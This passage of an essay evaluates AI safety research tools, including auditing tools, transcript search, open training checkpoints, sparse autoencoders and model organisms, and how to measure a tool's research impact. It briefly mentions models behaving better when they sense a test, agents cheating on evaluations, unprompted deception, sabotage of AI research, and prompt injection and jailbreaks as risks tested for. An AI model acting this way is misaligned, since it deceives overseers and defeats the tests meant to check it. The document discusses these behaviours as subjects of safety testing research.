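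A model may also notice that the situation is artificial and behave better than usual. An add-on called Dish is meant to reduce this problem. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes tests of complete coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) with their real instructions and tools, running inside an Inspect sandbox. This makes the test more like actual use but gives the auditor less control over the situation.

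Petri depends heavily on Inspect. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* mentions early uses on Claude models and in a joint project with OpenAI. Anthropic has since used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 onwards, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Inspect is therefore also useful indirectly, because it lets other people build tools like Petri without first writing the sandboxes and logs.

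Promptfoo, the nearest general equivalent to Petri, also attacks AI systems automatically, but its customers mostly worry about outsiders. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026) lists the risks it covers as prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the model reads), data leaks, jailbreaks and unsafe use of tools. Petri's tests for help with misuse overlap with these, but its tests for unprompted deception do not obviously do so. Businesses would presumably also like to know whether their agents might lie to them or send their files to a regulator, and commercial builders could extend their tools to test for this if customers started asking.

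### Docent and the problem of reading transcripts

An agent's transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a team will read only a few in full. Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for understanding AI systems, made Docent to search transcripts. A user describes a behaviour, such as cheating, and a model checks each transcript for it. Transluce gives the example of finding every case where an agent tried to open a file that didn't exist. Docent can then group the results, for instance by cause.

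When Transluce introduced Docent in March 2025, it reported a test on InterCode, the hacking benchmark in Inspect's tutorial. Transluce used Docent to find that GPT-4o had tried to use software packages that were missing from the environment. Adding the packages raised the share of tasks it solved from 68.6% to 78%, a net reduction of about 30% in its original failures (9.4 of 31.4 percentage points). An error of this size could make a model look safer than it is by lowering its score on a hacking test.

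The result is a good argument for reading transcripts but a weaker one for Docent. A missing package usually produces a plain error message, which an ordinary text search would find once somebody thought to look for it. A text search would have been less likely to find Transluce's other example, in which GPT-4o began to write nonsense about "chestnut facts" after repeatedly failing a task. Transluce did not report comparing Docent with a researcher who used a text search or gave the transcripts to a chatbot, so the time Docent saves is unknown.

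Here too, several safety groups have built similar tools. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* mentions AI-based tools the agency built to find and fix cases where models cheated in its tests. Meridian Labs offers Scout for the same broad purpose, and the UK AI Security Institute lists both Scout and Docent among the extensions for Inspect.

General platforms such as MLflow already store and display an agent's steps. Adding a model that searches those steps is a fairly small change, and companies have reason to want it. For example, Transluce suggests using Docent to find out why an agent fails on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and any developer of coding agents might want to know that. This supports Hobbhahn's view that a for-profit company could have built Docent, and makes it likely that commercial substitutes will improve.

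### Commercial demand and the sale of Promptfoo

Hobbhahn said the same about Inspect, and Promptfoo is some evidence that he was right. Webster and D'Angelo founded Promptfoo in 2024, the year Inspect was released, and made the basic program free. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, they say that more than 350,000 developers have used it, including teams at over a quarter of the 500 largest US companies. These are the founders' own figures, but even a much smaller number would far exceed the number of people working in AI safety.

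Promptfoo's developers say that tests for security, safety and other behavioural risks were the biggest obstacle for companies that wanted to release AI products. So there was commercial demand for some safety testing, and that demand produced a free tool without a safety grant. But Promptfoo's developers had different customers in mind than Inspect's developers did. A business wants to know whether its application will leak data or obey an attacker, while a government institute may want to know whether the underlying model can carry out a cyberattack by itself.

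On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo for an undisclosed price and would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI "coworkers". OpenAI would then own one of the most popular programs for testing models, including its own. Promptfoo's founders promised that it would stay open source and keep serving its users. TechInformed reports that OpenAI also said it would continue to develop the free version, but describes OpenAI's public commitments as limited.

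Promptfoo's sale to OpenAI need not compromise test results. Researchers can run the program on their own machines, read its code and maintain their own copy if OpenAI neglects it. Evaluators already use PyTorch, which came from Meta, without suspecting that it favours Meta's models. However, OpenAI will decide what Promptfoo's paid engineers work on next, and it has little reason to prioritise tests that expose flaws in its own models, or that only a regulator would want, over requests from Frontier's customers.

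Ownership matters more for the parts of a tool that define misbehaviour. A program that sends questions and saves the answers leaves little room for bias, but Petri's seed instructions and judge determine which behaviours count as misbehaviour and how severe they are. A developer that controlled them could, even unintentionally, set a test that its own models pass. Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs for roughly this reason, saying the move would help others see the results as neutral and credible.

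Commercial demand can therefore supply much of the software for testing behaviour, and it seems to be supplying more each year. It is a less reliable source of tools that are independent of the companies whose models are tested. Promptfoo was independent of the large AI companies until one of them offered to buy it, and its owners were entitled to accept.

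## Models and trained components made for research

A researcher who downloads a model's final weights can run the model, fine-tune it and edit its activations. Some questions need more than that:

- To learn when during training a model picked up an ability, researchers need checkpoints from along the way.
- To learn whether a model is repeating its training text, they need that text.
- To learn how an ability changes with size, they need several models that differ in size and in little else.
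- To look for concepts inside a model without choosing them in advance, they can use sparse autoencoders, but someone has to train a separate one for each place they want to look.
- To learn whether a method for catching deception works, they need a model that they already know to be deceptive.

Better code doesn't supply these models and components. Somebody has to pay to train them, which can cost millions of dollars. Most users of TransformerLens could have used plain PyTorch instead, but researchers who can't train their own models or components have to rely on what other people have trained and published. The sceptic therefore has to show that somebody without a safety motive would have published these models and components.

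### What Pythia offered in 2023

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) presented 16 language models from EleutherAI, with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. The researchers trained eight sizes of model on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and the same eight sizes on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Models trained on the same version of the Pile received the same text in the same order. The researchers saved 154 checkpoints of each model: one before training, ten during the first 512 steps, and one every 1,000 steps after that. Among the earlier model families they reviewed, OPT had as few as 2 checkpoints per model, BLOOM had 8 and GPT-Neo had 30.

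One of their experiments shows why the parts are more useful together. To test whether training text causes gender bias, they went back to a late checkpoint, changed the remaining text so that most of its pronouns were feminine, and repeated the last 7% or 21% of training. The models then scored lower on a test of gender bias. The experiment required a checkpoint from the right point in training, the exact text that came after it, and the training code. With only the final weights, a researcher could have fine-tuned the finished model on the new text, but that would have tested the effect of extra training rather than of changing the original text.

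Another experiment tested whether models do better on tasks whose terms appear often in the training text. In models of 2.8 billion parameters or more, this link appeared only after step 65,000, about 45% of the way through training. Earlier studies of the same question used models with too few checkpoints to see such a change.

Biderman and colleagues built Pythia for scientific research in general. They put consistency across model sizes ahead of performance, and even used a design they expected to make the smaller models worse. Their case studies are about bias, memorisation and word frequency. Safety researchers also benefited from Pythia, but the project didn't depend on them.

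### Whether OLMo replaced it

The nearest successor to Pythia is Ai2's OLMo series, which began in 2024. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, released with all their checkpoints, training data, code and logs. The release also covers stages after the main training that Pythia doesn't have, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, train it on preferences between answers, and apply reinforcement learning.

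Training the 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 GPUs, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour, excluding the research behind the training recipe. Public and commercial money pays for work like this. In 2025, Ai2 received a combined $152 million from NSF and Nvidia to build fully open AI models for science. According to GeekWire, Ai2 presented earlier versions of OLMo mainly as scientific tools but also aimed Olmo 3 at commercial use.

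Other groups publish their training data too. Ettinger and colleagues compare Olmo 3 with Stanford's Marin, Apertus, and LLM360's K2-V2. The LLM360 project released two 7-billion-parameter models with checkpoints in 2023, the same year as Pythia. Pythia was therefore only months ahead for someone who wanted to follow one mid-sized model through training, although later teams may have published more because Pythia had shown that people would use such releases.

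The later releases are less useful than Pythia for comparing models of different sizes. Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, compared with Pythia's eight, and Ai2 trained the larger Olmo 3 model on twice as much text as the smaller one in the last stage of base training.

Recent studies suggest that researchers now choose between the two according to the question:

- *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses Pythia alongside OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and LLM360's models to study the order in which skills emerge. The researchers treat Pythia as an earlier generation and leave out its two smallest sizes because they performed poorly. They took about 20 checkpoints from each model, far fewer than Pythia provides.
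- *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), from October, uses Pythia with OLMo and with a set of GPT-2 models that a Stanford team trained from different random starting points.
- *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), also from October, follows models through each stage of post-training. It uses OLMo and a few similar releases, because Pythia can't help with that question.

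The three papers show that some researchers still found Pythia useful more than three years after its release, when stronger models with public training data were available, but they are too few to show how common each choice is. On the whole, the evidence favours the sceptic, since neither EleutherAI nor Ai2 needed a safety motive to publish what safety researchers wanted.

### How to train a sparse autoencoder

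Sparse autoencoders are harder for a sceptic to dismiss, because they have fewer uses outside interpretability. The activations at one point in a model are a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. Interpretability researchers have evidence that much of the list is a sum of a few meaningful directions from a much larger set. A sparse autoencoder is trained to recover that larger set.

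Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe the design that Google DeepMind uses. An encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list f, and a decoder uses f to rebuild the activations as x̂:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one direction, or feature, and f gives the amount of each. The function σ, called JumpReLU, keeps a number that is above a learned threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. Training adjusts the weights and thresholds to make this loss as small as possible:

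loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the number of active features multiplied by a penalty λ. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that the two aims conflict. Using more features makes the reconstruction more accurate but harder to interpret.

Suppose 50 active features give an error of 0.20 and 100 give an error of 0.16. With λ at 0.001, the losses are 0.25 and 0.26, so training favours 50 features. With λ at 0.0005, the losses are 0.225 and 0.21, so training favours 100. Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so developers train several autoencoders for the same location and let users choose.

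Judging a trained autoencoder is also difficult. One test replaces the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them and measures how much worse the model predicts text. Lieberum and colleagues use this test, but they say researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of an autoencoder's quality.

### What a full set costs

A single autoencoder needs only modest compute. Lieberum and colleagues used eight of Google's TPUv3 chips to process a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds for an autoencoder with 131,000 features. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day, not counting the time to generate the activations.

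Covering a whole model is expensive because it takes so many autoencoders. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and Gemma 2 9B has 42. The team trained autoencoders at three places in each layer and in two widths, which makes (26 + 42) × 3 × 2 = 408 combinations. With several sparsity levels for each combination and some extra autoencoders, they released more than 2,000.

The team also had to store the activations. For 8 billion tokens, the activations from one location in Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 tebibytes of disk, and the whole project used about 20 pebibytes. Storing them for 10 to 100 days was still at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them. The project used more than 20% as much computing power as training GPT-3. Nanda was a co-author.

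Google DeepMind followed this with *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a larger set for its Gemma 3 models. It added many transcoders, which are close relatives of autoencoders. A transcoder predicts the output of one of the model's processing steps from that step's input, so its features describe what the step does. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* announcement (2025) gives the set's storage and parameter totals.

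| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, parts of 27B | All five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B |
| Components | Autoencoders and one set of transcoders | Autoencoders and transcoders for every layer, plus some that span layers |
| Chat versions | Three layers of the 9B model | Every size |
| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |
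| Data stored | About 22.5 petabytes | About 110 petabytes |

Components that span layers take the most computing resources to train. In a cross-layer transcoder, features at one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. A transcoder for a 26-layer model such as Gemma 3 1B therefore has 26 × 27 / 2 = 351 blocks of decoder weights instead of 26. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

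No university is likely to have matched either set. Google DeepMind's researchers had the hardware, a company willing to pay and a stated wish to help safety research. Other published autoencoders include Goodfire's and Llama Scope, a collection for Meta's Llama models, so a researcher who could accept a different model or fewer layers had alternatives.

These components also go out of date. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, Gemma Scope 2 nine months later, and Gemma 4 in April 2026. Gemma Scope 2 therefore covered the newest Gemma family for less than four months.

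### SAELens, Neuronpedia and circuit-tracer

Anyone can download the Gemma Scope weights from Hugging Face, and the encoder is one line of arithmetic, so a competent programmer could use them in plain PyTorch. SAELens, a library for training and using sparse autoencoders, makes this easier. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* page on Hugging Face shows how to load an autoencoder with SAELens by naming a release and a location. Some of the location names, such as `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre`, are the same as in TransformerLens.

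Without SAELens, the main risk is attaching an autoencoder in the wrong place. Lieberum and colleagues trained some autoencoders on attention outputs taken before the last linear step, and others on MLP outputs taken after normalisation. If a user takes the activations one step too early or too late, the autoencoder will still return a list of features, with no sign that they are wrong.

Neuronpedia saves researchers work in interpreting model features. The first Gemma Scope contains more than 30 million features, and each is only a numbered direction until someone finds out what activates it. Neuronpedia has pages for individual features, with examples of text that activates them, so researchers can browse them without a GPU. The Google DeepMind demo on the site lets visitors explore safety-relevant features in Gemma 3. The site also offers steering, bulk exports and an API.

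Models write many of the labels for such features. McDougall and colleagues used one version of this method to score their autoencoders. A model reads some passages that activate a feature and some that don't, then writes an explanation of the feature. It then gets more passages in random order and tries to use the explanation to pick out the ones that activate the feature. The explanations worked slightly less well for features that are active very often.

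The circuit-tracer library, which also runs on Neuronpedia, uses transcoders to trace how a model reached a particular answer. With attention patterns held fixed, one transcoder feature's direct effect on another is linear, so the library can calculate it exactly. It then graphs the features that were active on a prompt and removes those that contributed little. McDougall and colleagues tried this method on the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", where the model has to complete an abbreviation. They needed fewer features to explain the answer with cross-layer transcoders than with ordinary ones.

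Circuit-tracer needs trained transcoders to work, and far fewer people would use the transcoders without the software. The two are complements, like Ana's library and Ben's service.

### If the method disappoints

Sparse autoencoders are open to the objection that an expensive resource is worth little if the method behind it doesn't work, even if nobody else would have built it.

The evidence for autoencoders is mostly that researchers have used them. Google DeepMind says the first Gemma Scope enabled research on hallucination, finding secret information stored in a model, and training safer models. Wang and colleagues' "toxic persona" feature is another example. These cases show that autoencoders can contribute to safety research, but a cheaper method might have worked as well.

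Some of the doubts come from the developers themselves. McDougall and colleagues write that autoencoders introduce errors and miss some features. Over the year before the release, they became less excited about designing new kinds of autoencoder and more interested in debugging strange behaviour. Although they trained more than a trillion parameters, they still list as open the basic question of whether anyone can find practical tasks on which to compare autoencoders with simple baselines, and how autoencoders would perform.

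*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds formal evidence by calculating bounds on the "faithfulness gap", roughly how far a component's output can depart from what it is supposed to reproduce. For autoencoders from the Gemma Scope project, on Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B, the gap widened in deeper layers. The lower and upper bounds were also further apart than for a GPT-2 transcoder, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of bounding JumpReLU's sudden jump. Some of the apparent problem may therefore come from how they measured it. The bounds also don't measure how often the error changes a researcher's conclusion.

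The comparison with simple baselines matters more for some tasks than for others. A linear probe or a persona vector takes much less computing power than an autoencoder, but the researcher has to know what to look for and supply examples of it. An autoencoder can reveal something that nobody thought to look for. Gemma Scope may prove a poor use of computing power if safety researchers mostly want to monitor known risks, but it looks better if they want to find unknown ones.

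A public set is also useful to critics. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* tests autoencoders that other people had trained, from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. If the method does fail, published components will have helped researchers find out sooner and more cheaply, though a much smaller set would have provided most of that benefit.

### Models with a planted failure

Someone who tests a lie detector on an ordinary model doesn't know how many lies there are to find. A model organism solves this problem because its developers know what they trained it to do. The studies of secret knowledge that Google DeepMind mentions need a similar model, since researchers can score a guess only if they know the secret.

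Model organisms are much cheaper to make than checkpoints or autoencoders. With LoRA, one GPU is enough to train a 32-billion-parameter model to misbehave, so a published organism may save its next user only a few days. It is mainly useful as a shared test case. For instance, if Schreiber and Goldstein had tested the same published weights as Costa and Vicente, they could have ruled out differences in training settings as the reason their results differed.

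Nobody seems to have counted how often other teams reuse published model organisms. In work on emergent misalignment, the clearest reuse has been of data, such as the insecure-code examples, which researchers can use to train each new generation of models. A finished organism can't be transferred to a new model in this way. Organisms that researchers trained through OpenAI's service are even less useful to other teams, because nobody can download them.

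Planted failures may also be too easy to find. McDougall and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues (2025), whose title reports that narrow fine-tuning "leaves clearly readable traces in activation differences". A detector might therefore detect the fine-tuning and miss the same failure when it arises in ordinary training. Researchers can check for this by publishing each organism with a twin given equally narrow but harmless training, as Betley and colleagues did with secure code. If a detector flags 9 out of 10 organisms and 8 out of 10 twins, it is mostly detecting the fine-tuning.

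### Whether companies will keep publishing weights

All these components depend on somebody publishing capable models. General AI companies publish them for their own reasons, and so far these models have stayed fairly close to the frontier. Edwards and Emberson, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI in May 2026, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

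To measure the lag, they took the best open model available on each date and found the most recent time when the leading model was not significantly better on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of random resamplings of the scores. This test is generous, and the lag grew to six months when they required the open model to have the higher score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

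Other measures give a range of answers:

- Epoch AI had put the lag at three months in October 2025, so it may have grown slightly.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.
- yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used a different index and found that the open GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model at the time scored 60.
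- *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would turn Epoch's four months into nearly eight. However, outside testers often run open models through third-party services, which may serve them in a degraded form.

Edwards and Emberson acknowledge that their figure may be too low, partly because closed laboratories don't always release their best models. Newer evidence is more favourable to open models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues called the previous two months a breakout period and judged GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that had driven Anthropic's revenue growth.

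A lag of four to eight months is tolerable for most safety research. It hardly matters for studies of how training shapes a model, and Pythia's users were never working with frontier models. It matters more for studies of behaviour that appears only in the most capable models, where the time needed to train new components adds to the delay.

The releases are less certain to continue, because companies can stop whenever it suits them. Meta's Llama models had been a mainstay of interpretability research, but Epoch's data list Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through the company's own service. Alibaba publishes many Qwen models but offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a service. Many of the strongest open models in Epoch's data come from a few Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, so one change of policy in China could remove several suppliers at once. Google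 and OpenAI have also published weights, but for smaller models than their best.

If releases of open models stopped, existing research could continue because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, but it would become steadily less relevant. If the best open model were four months behind the best closed model when releases stopped, and closed models kept improving, it would be 16 months behind a year later.

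Fully open models, released with their data and checkpoints, have different backers. Ai2 had an interim chief executive by May 2026 but was still releasing new training software that October. If Ai2's public funding ended, a large safety funder could probably afford the computing time for another model like Olmo 3, at less than $3 million for the final run, but finding the team to build it would be harder.

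## Measuring how much a tool changed research

To judge whether a tool made a difference, developers and funders usually start with its download count, which is easy to get but is the weakest evidence available. The table ranks six kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, by how well they show what would have happened without the tool.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
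| Downloads | Somebody or something installs the tool | Most installs may be automatic |
| Citations | Researchers knew the tool and credited it | Many users don't cite their tools |
| Software dependencies | Other programs would need changing if the tool vanished | The changes might be easy |
| User surveys | What users think they would have done instead | Users are guessing, and satisfied ones may reply more |
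| Timed trials | Hours and errors on a set task | They miss any effect on which projects people attempt |
| Natural experiments | How research changed when access suddenly changed | They are rare and need a good comparison group |

### Why heavy use proves little

Download counts can overstate how many people use a library. Many software teams have a server that tests their code after every change, often starting from a clean environment and downloading every package again. A team of five that makes 20 changes a day and tests each on four versions of Python can download the same library 80 times a day, or 20,000 times in a year of 250 working days. Installing a package also downloads the packages it depends on, so everyone who installs nnterp downloads NNsight too. Download counts can understate use as well, since a laboratory can download a library once and share the copy among 50 people.

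Counts of people are better, but they are hard to compare. Promptfoo has a reported 350,000 users, and Inspect has 240 contributors. Trying a program once takes a few minutes, while contributing code takes hours or days, so Inspect's smaller number may represent more commitment.

Neither number shows what these people would have used otherwise. Apollo Research's runs now add to Inspect's usage figures, though Apollo could already test agents with its own framework. A student who uses a shared service once, for a study that would have been impossible elsewhere, adds almost nothing to usage figures but may have gained more than Apollo did.

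Citations miss many of a tool's users. *Quantifying the impact of biobanks and cohort studies* (2025) examined biobanks, which store human samples and associated data. On average, 41.1% of the articles connected with a biobank cited none of its reference papers. *Do organisms need an impact factor?* describes a similar problem with laboratory animals and antibodies, whose use is harder to track than that of papers. The centres that supply these materials rely heavily on grants, so missing citations can cost them money.

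If the tool is software, an evaluator can avoid part of this problem by searching the code published with each paper for the line that imports it. The same search finds other programs that depend on the tool, as Petri depends on Inspect. But an import may be left over from an abandoned experiment, or may save the researcher only ten lines of code.

A survey can ask researchers, "In your last project, what would you have done if this library hadn't existed, and how long would it have taken?" This is better than asking "How useful is this library?", which invites praise. The survey should also include people who tried the tool and stopped using it.

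A timed trial would replace these guesses with measurements. Researchers could each do two similar patching tasks, one with TransformerLens and one with plain PyTorch, in random order and with the coding agents they normally use. The organisers could include a known trap, such as a model whose layers return their outputs in an unexpected format, and count how many people get a wrong answer without noticing. If the time saved had a standard deviation of 3 hours across participants, the average for 36 people would have a standard error of 3/√36, or half an hour, which is precise enough to detect a saving of two hours. The trial couldn't show whether participants would have chosen a different project with a better tool.

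### Rebuilding free software once or many times

Another approach is to estimate the cost of replacing a tool. Economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou did this for open-source software in 2024. Their abstract, which Willison (2025) quotes, gives a cost of $4.15 billion to rewrite all widely used open-source packages once (the "supply-side" value) and $8.8 trillion if every company that uses a package had to write its own replacement (the "demand-side" value).

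The Decoder's *Study open source and nearly 3000 developers are the digital foundation* explains that the economists combined data on code inside companies' products with data on code that the public uses through company websites. The larger value is very uncertain, because *The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024) reports a range from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. The larger value is more than 2,000 times the smaller one mainly because it counts the same work again for each company.

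Both values differ from the software's counterfactual value, which is what users would lose without it. Suppose a library has 500 users. Rewriting it once would take 800 hours, and having every user rewrite it would take 400,000. But if each user could manage with plain PyTorch by working 20 extra hours a year, none of them would spend 800 hours on a private replacement. Together they would lose 10,000 hours a year, so it would make sense for one of them to rebuild the library and share it. If that took six months, users would lose 5,000 hours in the meantime, and the total loss, including the rewriting, would be 5,800 hours. That is far below 400,000 but well above 800, because most of the loss comes from the wait.

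Funders therefore have reason to doubt a claim that a tool is worth its development cost multiplied by its number of users. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou show how much companies rely on shared code, but they didn't set out to estimate what one more tool would add.

### Cell lines that moved to a public collection

Biology has better evidence on research tools, because events outside researchers' control sometimes changed who could get a material. *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (Furman and Stern, 2010) studied the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC), a non-profit library that checks, stores and distributes cells and microorganisms. Researchers often get such materials from each other instead, but then they depend on the owner's goodwill and on the sample being correctly labelled. For example, a fast-growing cell line called HeLa had contaminated dozens of other lines widely used in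 the 1970s, casting doubt on years of cancer research.

A simple comparison would have greatly exaggerated the ATCC's effect. Articles linked to its materials received over 220% more citations than similar articles in the same journals, but important discoveries are more likely to end up in a major collection. Furman and Stern therefore studied three smaller collections that moved to the ATCC for reasons unrelated to the importance of their materials. Two moved because their institutes had funding problems, and the third because the scientist in charge changed jobs. Other researchers could get the materials before the move, so the study compares the ATCC with a less convenient substitute.

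The three collections gave them 108 articles, each of which they matched with a related article from the same journal and year. They then estimated a model of roughly this form:

log(expected citations) = article effect + age effect + year effect + ψ × D,

where D is 1 after the material becomes available from the ATCC and 0 before. The article effect allows for some papers being more important than others, while the age and year effects allow for the usual rise and fall in citations. The move multiplies expected citations by e^ψ. The main estimate was a 125% increase, which corresponds to a ψ of about 0.81. When Furman and Stern let the ATCC articles follow their own trend over time, the increase fell to about 68%. Across all their versions it ranged from 57% to 135%.

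They also tested several other explanations. They found no clear upward trend in citations to the articles over the nine years before the move, so the later rise doesn't appear to continue an earlier one. Citations to the same scientists' closely related papers also rose, when they should have fallen if researchers had merely switched from one material to another. The gain grew with time, from about 40% just after the move to over 125% ten years later.

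MIT News' *How research goes viral* reports a gain of 70% for articles in leading journals and 116% in lesser-known ones. This fits the idea that the ATCC's checks help most when researchers are less sure whether to trust a result, though the difference was only weakly significant in Furman and Stern's manuscript.

They also roughly estimated the cost of each extra citation. Adding a material to the collection cost at most about $10,000. For a typical article from a biology department outside the top ten, a 68% gain on 14.3 citations over five years is 9.7 extra citations, at about $1,030 each. By a low estimate, funding new research cost about $2,890 per citation. The collection was nearly three times as cost-effective by this measure, and more than ten times as cost-effective for articles like those that had actually moved. This is the study's most encouraging result for people who fund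 tools, although citations are a poor measure of a finding's value.

### Mice behind a patent and a cheap sensor

In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) studied a legal barrier to using engineered mice. DuPont controlled patents on two methods of engineering them, Cre-lox and Onco. Academics who wanted a licence had to report their progress to DuPont every year, limit how they shared mice, and give the company a share of revenue from any commercial product. Creating a new mouse instead took at least 18 months. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements with DuPont that gave academics free access on simple terms.

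The study followed citations to 2,171 articles that each introduced a new mouse. The agreements affected 130 of these. Most of the others described "knock-out" mice, which were also made with a patented method, but the University of Utah had never enforced that patent. After the agreements, annual citations to the affected articles rose by 30% relative to the rest.

The two kinds of mouse show how much the effect depends on substitutes. The Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier, had already been distributing Onco mice in defiance of DuPont, so researchers could get them if they accepted some legal risk. Citations to the Onco articles rose by 27%. Cre-lox mice had been much harder to get, and citations to the Cre-lox articles rose by 47%. There were only 28 Cre-lox articles, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but one would expect a larger rise for the mice that had been harder to get.

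Much of the growth came from senior authors who had not cited the mouse before. Their citations rose by 38%, while the 13% rise among previous users was too small to distinguish from chance. In the published version, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) also report that easier access did not reduce the creation of new mice, which had been a concern because patents are supposed to reward people for creating them.

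Teodoridis used a similar event in *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*. Programmers hacked Microsoft's Kinect, a motion sensor, which suddenly made motion-sensing technology much cheaper for researchers. Teams then had less need for motion-sensing specialists, and specialists from other areas could take part more easily. An evaluator who asks only a tool's established users how many hours it saved them will miss these newcomers.

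### What carries over to AI safety tools

The methods apply to safety tooling better than the percentages do. A safety library is also likely to support models that researchers already find interesting, so its users' success doesn't show what the library contributed. Sudden changes in access can help separate the library's effect from the models' existing appeal, as can a comparison group that was equally promising but didn't gain access.

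How much a tool changes research probably depends on what researchers could do before it existed. Without a Cre-lox mouse, they faced 18 months of work or a restrictive licence, whereas a researcher who doesn't have TransformerLens can write a hook in an hour. Open weights, large sets of sparse autoencoders and shared services for very large models are more like the mice, because most researchers can't replace them by themselves.

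Furman and Stern's result still gives some support for building more convenient tools, because the cells were already available before they moved to the ATCC. But getting cells from a busy scientist is less reliable than downloading PyTorch. Part of the ATCC's value also came from checking its materials, a benefit that a library lacks if it only shortens the code. The closest software equivalent may be nnterp's automatic tests, or the tests that compare TransformerLens's adapters with the original models.

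The gain from the ATCC was still growing ten years after the move, whereas Gemma Scope 2 fell behind Google's newest models within months. An AI tool may have to produce its benefits much sooner to be worth building, though some resources, such as Pythia, stay useful for years.

Citations are also a worse measure in AI safety than in biology. Furman and Stern argue that a biology paper usually cites an article about a material because it used the material or built closely on the findings. AI researchers may use a library without citing it, or cite it only as background. Even a perfect count of the papers that used a tool wouldn't show whether any of those papers made AI systems safer.

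### Coding a sample of papers

A small team could start with a random sample of, say, 300 safety papers from several years and types of work. The NNsight team and Miller and colleagues have surveyed papers on a similar scale, but neither survey tried to estimate what researchers would have done without a particular tool.

Two people would independently give each paper one of three codes:

- Absent, if the researchers used no safety-specific tool.
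- Replaceable, if they used one but a competent programmer with the same hardware could have obtained the result without it in two weeks or less.
- Essential, if that would have taken longer or been impossible.

The two-week limit is arbitrary, so the team should set it in advance and report how the results change with a limit of one week or two months. The coders also have to consider the substitutes that existed when the researchers did the work. A study from 2022 might have needed a tool whose equivalent a coding agent could now write in an afternoon.

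Some papers will be hard to classify, so the team should report how often the coders agree beyond what chance would produce. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose both coders call 50% of papers absent, 40% replaceable and 10% essential. By chance they would agree on 0.5² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 42% of papers. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or about 0.66. That is decent agreement, but the disagreements could still matter if most are about which tools were essential. For those papers, the team could ask the researchers what they would have done without the tool.

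At half an hour per paper for each coder, the coding would take 300 hours. If 30 of the 300 papers needed a safety-specific tool, the estimate would be 10%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The sample would leave out projects that researchers abandoned for lack of a tool, so the team needs a second method to detect work that a tool made possible.

### Comparing model families before and after support

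That method could follow Furman and Stern. When a library adds support for a family of models, the team counts papers that study the internals of those models in the year before and in a later year. It leaves a gap of perhaps six months between the two, because papers that appear just after the change probably began before it. It then does the same for a similar family that the library doesn't support. The numbers here are invented:

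| | Papers before | Papers after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported family | 10 | 18 | +8 |
| Other family | 10 | 13 | +3 |

The estimated effect of support is 8 − 3 = 5 papers. Subtracting the other family's growth removes anything that affected both equally, such as more researchers entering the field or better coding agents.

This calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that without support, the first family would also have gained 3 papers. The team also has to decide whether "parallel" means gaining the same number of papers or growing by the same percentage. Both give the same answer here because the families start with the same number of papers. If the other family had gone from 20 papers to 26, assuming equal gains would give an effect of 8 − 6 = 2. With equal percentage growth, the supported family would have grown by 30% to 13 papers without support, so the effect would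 again be 5. The biology studies use percentages, which makes sense when some articles or models start out much more popular than others.

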